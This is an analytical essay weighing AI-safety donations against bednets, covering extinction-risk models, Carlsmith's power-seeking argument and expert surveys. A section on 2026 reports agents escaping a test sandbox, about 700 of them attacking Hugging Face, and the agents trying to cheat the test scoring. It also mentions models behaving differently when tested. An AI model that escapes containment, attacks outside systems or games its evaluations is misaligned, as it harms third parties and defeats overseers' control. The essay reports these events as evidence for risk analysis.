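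Concern about AI risk probably sped up AI development to some extent. It is much harder to say whether it also made AI safer overall, because nobody can see what would have happened without OpenAI and Anthropic. Even the effect of faster development on safety is unclear. It leaves less time to prepare, but the early release of ChatGPT also alerted governments and the public to what was coming.

This history gives a donor good reason to doubt whether some safety spending does more good than harm, but less reason to doubt all of it. Starting a company to build the most advanced models is an unusually risky way to make AI safer. Tests for dangerous abilities, or research on how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI, do less to help anyone sell a product. A 45% to 60% chance that the money helps may be a fair estimate for the company but much too low for the tests.

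### What to do when the direction is unclear

A donor who accepts the maximality rule and can't rank AI work against bednets may choose either, and she can let other reasons decide. For example, she can buy bednets because children at risk of malaria have a strong claim to her help. But she shouldn't say that bednets do the most good overall, since their long-run effects are unclear too.

She could also pay for research before deciding. Suppose a study could predict whether the $1 billion of AI safety funding would help or harm, and would be right four times in five. She funds the programme only if the study finds that it would help. If the programme has a 45% chance of helping, this plan lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 in 100,000 on average, while funding the programme immediately would raise it by 0.2 in 100,000. If the chance is 60%, the plan lowers the risk by 0.8 in 100,000, while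 immediate funding would lower it by 0.4 in 100,000. Ignoring the cost of the study, doing the research first is better for every probability from 45% to 60%, so it is the better choice even under the maximality rule.

But such a study may not be possible. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a model behave better, but not how much it will intensify competition between companies over the next decade. Years after ChatGPT appeared, people still disagree about the effects of training models with human feedback. DiGiovanni would add that research also has unforeseen long-run effects, and he denies that either funding research or saving money avoids the problem.

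Another drawback of Greaves and MacAskill's fallback, saving the money, is that it takes time. If the greatest danger from AI comes in the next few decades, a donor who waits for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. The delay hardly matters for dangers that may be centuries away.

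## Does a higher risk of extinction make preventing it more valuable?

If a donation lowers the risk that AI ends humanity this century, how much good it does depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. If something else is likely to kill everyone within a few centuries, the donation only briefly delays extinction. Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think it is very high. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates usually weaken the case for reducing the risk.

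He begins with a model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, each carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

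Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. A humanity that survives gets this century and everything it can expect afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The cut is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk of extinction is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving the 20% risk is ten times as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century at either level. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher, at 0.05 centuries for a 20% risk and 0.5 centuries for a 2% risk.

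Thorstad's result removes the astronomical numbers, but AI safety work can still save more lives than bednets for the same money. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers this century's risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If the total risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this one is worth five centuries of ten billion lives each, or 50 billion lives, so the money saves 500,000 lives in expectation. Spent on bednets, it would save 250,000, which makes AI work twice as good rather than 4,000 times. But someone who accepts Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI alone, and thinks $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it, should expect to save 50 million lives, 200 times as many as bednets would.

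### If the future gets better

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may be alive or their lives may be better. Thorstad therefore models the value of each century as growing over time. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one. With quadratic growth it is worth 100 times as much, and with cubic growth 1,000 times. Cubic growth might happen if people settled space in every direction. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value.

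| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth helps optimists much more than pessimists. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 centuries, so it will probably miss most of the growth. One participant in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online discussion of Thorstad's argument, objected that a civilisation might expand quickly and then level off, with each century perhaps a billion times as valuable as the present one. That would restore the astronomical numbers even at high risk, but only if the expansion came soon.

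Safety work might also lower the risk in later centuries, for example by founding lasting institutions, but this helps less than one might expect. Permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries.

### The time of perils

Things look very different if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

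fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century after that, a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of reaching safety by two percentage points. The safe future is worth 999 centuries, so the cut is worth about 20 centuries, compared with 0.1 under a constant 20% risk.

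| Risk per century after the danger | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

A higher risk of extinction makes preventing it more valuable only if the dangerous period is short. Thorstad compares humanity's situation to that of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts a year, she has practically no chance of surviving, and would do better to enjoy the days she has.

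Pessimism about this century and pessimism about later ones therefore have opposite effects on the value of safety work. If the risk will be 0.1% per century from next century on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries if that risk is 20%, but only 10 centuries if it is 10%. High risk now makes safety work more valuable, as common sense suggests, provided the danger passes soon enough, which at 20% per century means within about five centuries. Thorstad's surprising result comes from assuming that whatever makes this century dangerous will make all the others dangerous too.

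### Will the danger pass?

There is some reason to assume that the risk will stay high. New technology has made the present dangerous, and future technology will be more powerful. Thorstad examines three arguments that the risk will fall anyway and finds none of them persuasive.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. Suppose all countries united under a government that cared about everyone's survival. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so this government would be responsible for at most twenty times as many people as each of theirs is. Even if risk fell in proportion, it would drop only from 20% to 1%.

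The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that people buy more safety as they get richer. In his model, risk is proportional to Cᵋ/Hᵝ, where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects risk. Richer people value extra consumption less and have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk may rise for centuries before it falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the worst dangers, such as AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology, not consumption. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, when each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

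Settling other planets is the third possibility. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20% risk of perishing in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million. But the risks aren't independent if a single misaligned AI could reach every settlement. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would defeat a machine able to take over the Earth, and he thinks settlements far enough apart to be safe won't exist for many millennia. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to him, suggests that some settlers would cut off all contact with other worlds, and that a few surviving settlements would be enough for a long future. One commenter answered that sending an automated probe to a distant colony is much easier than sending colonists. Such a probe could reach a settlement even if cutting off contact had kept out dangerous programs.

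Thorstad also considers the hypothesis unlikely before hearing any argument for it, because few quantities rise sharply, fall almost to zero and then stay there forever. A participant in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that risk must have been low for most of human history, so the surprising claim is that it is high now. Once we accept that claim, a return to low risk is no stranger than risk staying at 20% per century forever. This is a fair answer to anyone who gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, but a weaker answer to Thorstad's further point that risk might fall for a while and then rise again whenever someone invented a new weapon.

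Another objection is that each century of survival is evidence that the risk is lower than people feared. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% per century forever or 0.1% per century forever. If humanity survives ten centuries, the chance that the true figure is 0.1% rises to about 90%. Today, the expected value of the future is about 500 centuries, compared with nine if the risk were a constant 10%. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 0.1 centuries, because it is worth exactly that whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. Multiplying the average risk by the average future would wrongly combine the high risk of one possible world with the long future of the other. The cut is worth far more only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

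### AI as the end of the danger

An aligned superintelligence, one that reliably did what people wanted, might create such a world. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote, though many longtermists think it is the best one. In comments that appear in *Duration of the time of perils*, Carl Shulman suggests that aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. So although AI would be the greatest danger, it could also end the dangerous period this century, which is the most favourable case in the table.

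Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, according to a forum summary of the same name, reports Thorstad's objection that there is no empirical basis for expecting risk to fall close to zero, and that it could not plausibly stay there for billions of years. Thorstad also doubts that AI will improve itself fast enough to become superintelligent soon. The lack of evidence is a problem, since nobody has observed a superintelligence. But the argument doesn't depend on risk staying low for billions of years. At 0.1% per century, humanity would last about 100,000 years on average, which is enough to make the 10% cut worth 20 centuries.

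AI could also leave the risk permanently higher. It might speed up the invention of weapons, and if several countries had superintelligent systems, none might be able to police the others. Even a well-behaved system might not keep the same values for a million years. Suppose humanity avoids an AI catastrophe this century but then faces a 40% risk of extinction in every later one. Surviving this century then adds two and a half centuries, on average, to humanity's future, and Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars saves 250,000 lives, as many as it would if spent on bednets. If the risk in later centuries falls to 0.1% instead, the money saves 100 million lives.

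A donor who doesn't know what will happen has to weigh these possibilities. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, AI work saves about 42 times as many lives as bednets. If the chance is only 1%, it saves six times as many. A critic who thinks AI work saves no more lives than bednets would have to be nearly certain that the risk will never fall to a lasting low level, and would also have to expect later risks to be above 20% or the money to achieve less than Greaves and MacAskill assume.

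Thorstad grants that even a small chance of permanent safety can give risk reduction enormous value. He doesn't rest his case on this argument alone. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, he said he distrusts single objections that claim to refute longtermism and prefers to combine many modest ones. This strategy is sensible against an argument whose advantage comes from very large numbers, but it works less well against the estimates that were never so large.

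AI systems that provided lasting safety could also preserve a dictatorship, which would count as success in a model where extinction is the only catastrophe. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people can also shape the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. But the value of this work also depends on how long the future lasts. Making every later century 1% better is worth about ten centuries if the risk of extinction will be 0.1% per century, but only 0.04 centuries if it stays at 20%.

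### Correcting published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published calculations. One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the cumulative risk over all of them. Bostrom is right that, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake over a billion years, cutting the cumulative risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. But for humanity to have a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). This is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that pessimists assume. People today also have little control over risks in the distant future.

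Greaves and MacAskill avoid this mistake because they multiply the reduction in this century's extinction risk by the expected number of later lives. But their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives amounts to 10,000 centuries, and humanity could expect to last that long only if the risk after this century were about one in 10,000 per century.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything the project doesn't address. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, a total of 10¹⁶ years of life. The highest of their three risk estimates was between 0.5% and 2% per century, which gives a cost of between 12.5 and 50 cents per year of life.

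Thorstad adds the assumption that the total risk is 20% per century. If biological catastrophes contribute b to the total risk r, cutting that contribution by 1% in every century lengthens the expected future by 0.01b/[r(r − 0.01b)] centuries. When r is 20% and b is 2%, the gain is 0.005 centuries, or five billion years of life at $50 each. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the gain is 0.01b/r, which is 0.001 centuries, or a billion years of life at $250 each.

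| Calculation | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $0.125–0.50 |
| With 20% total risk, cutting biological risk in every century | $50–200 |
| With 20% total risk, cutting biological risk in this century only | $250–1,000 |
| Global health programmes, for comparison | About $100 |

The last version of the calculation gives a cost of at least $35,000 with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two lower estimates of biological risk. But if total risk is only 1% per century, their highest estimate gives a cost of no more than $50, and biosecurity does better than global health. As with AI, most of the disagreement is about how dangerous later centuries will be.

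The third mistake is to assume that the future will hold as many people as resources allow. Women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. With 25 billion future lives at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI spending would save 250,000 of them, again the same number as spending the money on bednets.

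Fertility might recover, perhaps because groups with large families become a larger share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' preference for large families. He is right that nobody should take a constant population of ten billion for granted, but a forecast that extends today's birth rates over many centuries deserves no more confidence. Such a forecast also leaves out digital minds, which Thorstad thinks might multiply much faster than people if their designers made them want to.

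Space settlement may also be slow. Tarsney assumes that it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, whereas Thorstad assumes that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers to a star five light-years away. On Thorstad's assumption, reducing existential risk beats health programmes only if the annual risk of extinction is below about one in 69,000, compared with one in 7,400 on Tarsney's.

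### Do populations recover?

Whether extinction is a special case also depends on whether populations recover from smaller disasters. In the models that Alexandrie and Eden use, populations never make up their losses. A disaster that kills 10% of people is therefore a tenth as bad as extinction, and preventing it is worth as much as preventing extinction if it is ten times as likely.

The same reasoning applies to saving lives one at a time. A billion dollars of bednets saves 250,000 of the eight billion people alive, or one in 32,000. If those people have children at the usual rate, every later generation will be larger by one part in 32,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the same sum spent on AI safety saves one part in 100,000 of the future in expectation. In these models, bednets therefore do about three times as much for the far future, however large that future is.

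This result holds only if nothing pulls the population back to a fixed size. If land or food limits how many people can live, the population will eventually recover from any disaster short of extinction, and saving people with bednets will make no lasting difference to its size. But past populations recovered when food supply was the main limit on their size. It no longer is in rich countries, where birth rates are low despite plenty of food, so a future recovery is less certain than past ones suggest.

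The advantage of bednets also depends on a cautious estimate of 0.1% for the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the risk is 10%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the money saves a thousandth of the future. AI work then does 32 times as much for later generations as bednets do, even if populations never recover from smaller disasters.

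## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can money prevent it?

Comparisons with bednets have used risks of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 10%, and most have assumed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. Nobody can measure either quantity, but there is a detailed argument for the probability of catastrophe that we can check step by step.

### The argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith set out the best-known version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. More power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with goals its developers didn't intend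 may try to gain and keep power. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
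|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
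| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If someone now gives the first two premises 95% each because of recent progress in AI, and keeps his original figures for the rest, the result is 9%.

Small disagreements about each premise produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. If every premise has a 90% probability, the overall risk is 53%, but at 50% each it falls to 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to 40%. Open Philanthropy published reviews of his argument, in which Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002% and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 77%. Thorstad's figure is roughly the risk at which AI work and bednets save the same number of lives per dollar. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at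 stake and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of that risk, $100 of AI work would save 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than $100 of bednets.

Splitting an argument into many premises can make its conclusion look too unlikely. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. They may also overlook how much one premise supports the next. For example, a world that has already let AI do a trillion dollars of damage is probably bad at correcting its mistakes. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it and, in his view, such specific predictions usually turn out wrong.

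### Objections to the premises

The weakest part of the argument in 2021 was the evidence that AI systems would seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), by Rose Hadshar, found many cases of systems exploiting badly specified goals, but no public example of a system seeking power against its developers' wishes.

Philosophers have since questioned the theoretical case too. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would tend to preserve its desires and favour choices that leave it more options later, but he finds no similar tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at most weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. Even if power would help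 an agent reach its goal, trying to seize it may be a bad plan, just as robbing a bank is usually a bad way to get money.

This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence combined with almost any goal leads to catastrophe. It is less reassuring about the systems that companies build, because those systems' goals aren't random. Developers train them to finish long tasks despite obstacles, which sometimes include human oversight. Developers can also train them to accept correction, so how likely they are to seek power depends largely on how well the training works.

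Thorstad attacks a different assumption in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). Many arguments for AI risk depend on the assumption that once AI can do AI research, each system will quickly design a better one, until machines are far more intelligent than people. He replies that good ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, for example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

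Thorstad may be right that progress would be slower than many people fear. The usual reply is that AI could supply the extra researchers by running thousands of copies of itself, but the copies would still need chips and would have to wait for experiments to finish. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Slower progress would mainly make his fifth premise less likely, because people would have more time to notice failures and correct them.

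The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies must redesign their work around a new technology before it has much effect. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, and argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail at minor tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of important ones. They think society can handle AI with ordinary tools such as audits, access controls and human supervision, and that drastic limits on who can build it would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

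The argument that slow adoption protects against an AI catastrophe is strongest for hospitals, banks and power grid operators, which have reasons to be careful and are slow to change. It is weaker for AI companies, which run their most capable systems internally before anyone else can use them. If a system escapes while its developers are testing it, slow adoption by everyone else offers little protection.

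Killing everyone would also be difficult in practice. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science. He says that even after designing a lethal virus, someone would have to make it by following the right steps in the right order and conditions, and one mistake would ruin the process. This makes a sudden extermination less likely, but Carlsmith's fifth premise requires only that people permanently lose power.

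### Could a catastrophe build up slowly?

Carlsmith's premises cover only catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative one results from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in the news, automation might put millions out of work, and surveillance might weaken democratic opposition. A large cyberattack that a healthier society would have survived might then cause a collapse.

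If she is right, the total risk from AI is higher than an estimate of takeover alone suggests, and work on disinformation or surveillance may also reduce existential risk. But a slow decline gives people time to respond, and many societies have recovered from propaganda, unemployment and war. Anyone who argues that accumulated harms are an existential risk must therefore explain why the damage would be permanent, and the most plausible explanation is a lasting dictatorship.

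### What the surveys found

The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the average as 16.2%.

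AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

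The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks more precise questions. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The figure is 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

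The institute also consults superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
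| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |

These figures measure different things. Losing 10% of humanity would be the worst disaster in history but would leave more than seven billion people alive, while permanent disempowerment might kill nobody. We also can't get an overall probability from the panel's two figures without knowing how likely each scenario is. In an earlier wave of the same panel, the average expert guessed that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that rapid progress had happened, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. That 23% is not a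 direct estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

### How far to trust the numbers

Researchers' forecasts about AI vary greatly with the wording of the question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the typical researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2098. In 2023, the median researcher put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 5%, but a different group gave 10% for the same outcome caused by people losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should be no higher than the first.

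Survey results also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to an audience at Harvard, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are more worried than most. The AI Impacts surveys cover a much broader group, but about 90% of those invited didn't respond. If none of the nonrespondents would have given an estimate of 10% or more, then only about 4% of all the researchers invited would have done so. That is an extreme assumption. Portfolio also notes that the sample may be biased because researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, as those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list.

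Their absence may lower the result, since several of them give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he called this a personal view, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). These researchers know the technology better than most people, but they may have chosen their jobs because they were worried.

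Superforecasters have better records at prediction, but AI has repeatedly surprised them. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, which doesn't show that they also underestimated its danger. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

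No forecaster has a record of predicting human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. In the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said "nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that such predictions aren't scientific if no one can prove or disprove them. She is right about the final probability, but evidence can support or weaken the premises behind it, for example by showing whether systems evade their developers' controls.

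The surveys show that concern about AI is common among people who study it. They make Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% look overconfident, unless he has an argument that thousands of researchers have missed. But a donor can't use them to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%. If she accepts Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about the money and the size of the future, she doesn't need to know, because AI work would do far more good than bednets even if the risk were 0.1%. The exact probability matters much more to someone who expects humanity's future to be short.

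### What changed in 2026

A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report 2026 in February. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving at some of them, such as working without supervision. It also noted that models increasingly behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested, which makes tests a less reliable guide to how they will behave in use.

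In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

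The attack is important evidence for Carlsmith's argument. Hundreds of agents cooperated to break into another company's systems, and this happened outside a simulation. No one had told them to do it. They did it because it helped them with their assigned task. It is now hard to argue that systems capable of such behaviour will engage in it only if someone designs them to.

But the agents' attack was apparently aimed at a better score, not lasting power over people, and it caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Someone can therefore accept the investigators' account and still doubt that similar behaviour would lead to a catastrophe. Hubinger says the risk from today's models is low. He is concerned about much more capable systems, for which he says researchers don't yet have a plan.

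Progress towards such systems was fast. OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results by AI in October, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that AI would come to improve itself. He has a professional interest in OpenAI's success, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* doubts that results so far show a sustained acceleration. Still, self-improvement is no longer a concern only for outsiders. Pachocki, Hinton and Greaves are among the authors of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

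Whether the attack makes catastrophe more or less likely depends partly on whether companies and governments respond in time. Carlsmith expected early failures to lead to recalls, new laws and safer designs, as accidents did in the nuclear industry, and this was one of his main reasons for thinking that humanity might keep control. It would be a bad sign if companies just fixed that fault and carried on as before.

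### Is AI safety still neglected?

Greaves and MacAskill's argument relied on figures from when Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on these risks. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. The British government put an initial £100 million into what became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI, but did not say how much would go to each.

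Companies' spending on safety is harder to count. Much of their safety research also makes their models more useful, so they would probably do it anyway. They can also abandon their commitments. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Total spending aimed mainly at preventing catastrophe is probably now hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the figure depends on what one includes.

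A simple way to model diminishing returns is to assume that every doubling of a year's spending removes the same share of the risk. Adding $1 billion to $30 million is about five doublings, so if that removes 1% of the risk, each doubling removes about 0.2%. Adding $1 billion to $300 million is only about two doublings. The table still uses Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk and their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives.

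| Annual spending before the extra $1 billion | Share of the risk removed | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 1% | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| $300 million | 0.41% | 41 | 1,700 times |
| $3 billion | 0.08% | 8 | 330 times |
| $30 billion | 0.009% | 0.9 | 37 times |

Diminishing returns therefore hardly affect the argument if the future is long. But if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, AI work was only twice as cost-effective as bednets to begin with, and a tenfold rise in spending on it would make bednets the better choice. A higher estimate of the risk from AI would again favour AI work.

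The model may underestimate how much new money would help. Companies have little commercial reason to fund some kinds of work, such as methods for verifying an international agreement, so this work may be as neglected as the whole field was in 2021. Or the model may overestimate the benefit, because a field with few experienced researchers can't use a sudden billion dollars well.

### Would $1 billion avert 1% of catastrophes?

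On Carlsmith's premises, removing 1% of the risk means lowering any one of his probabilities by 1% of its value. For example, safety research that made it easier to build systems that don't seek power would have to lower the probability of the third premise from 40% to 39.6%. No experiment could detect so small a change, so the 1% figure has to rest on judgement.

One way to examine the figure is to break it into the steps that would have to succeed. Suppose that in a fifth of the cases where AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe, more research could find a solution in time. Suppose also that the extra billion would make the difference in a fifth of those cases, and that companies would then adopt the solution in a quarter. Multiplying these fractions gives a reduction of 1% of the risk. None of the three fractions seems absurd, but if each were ten times smaller, the benefit would be a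 thousand times smaller, or 0.001% of the risk.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, provides the best available evidence that action would help. The experts judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 types of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical safeguards in place, they put only five above 10%. But the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The safeguards would also depend mainly on governments and AI developers, so the study doesn't show how much difference a donor's money would make.

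There is better evidence that money can buy the earlier steps. OpenAI could turn to METR and Redwood Research, which rely heavily on donations, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The public learned from their investigation what had happened, though it came too late to prevent the attack.

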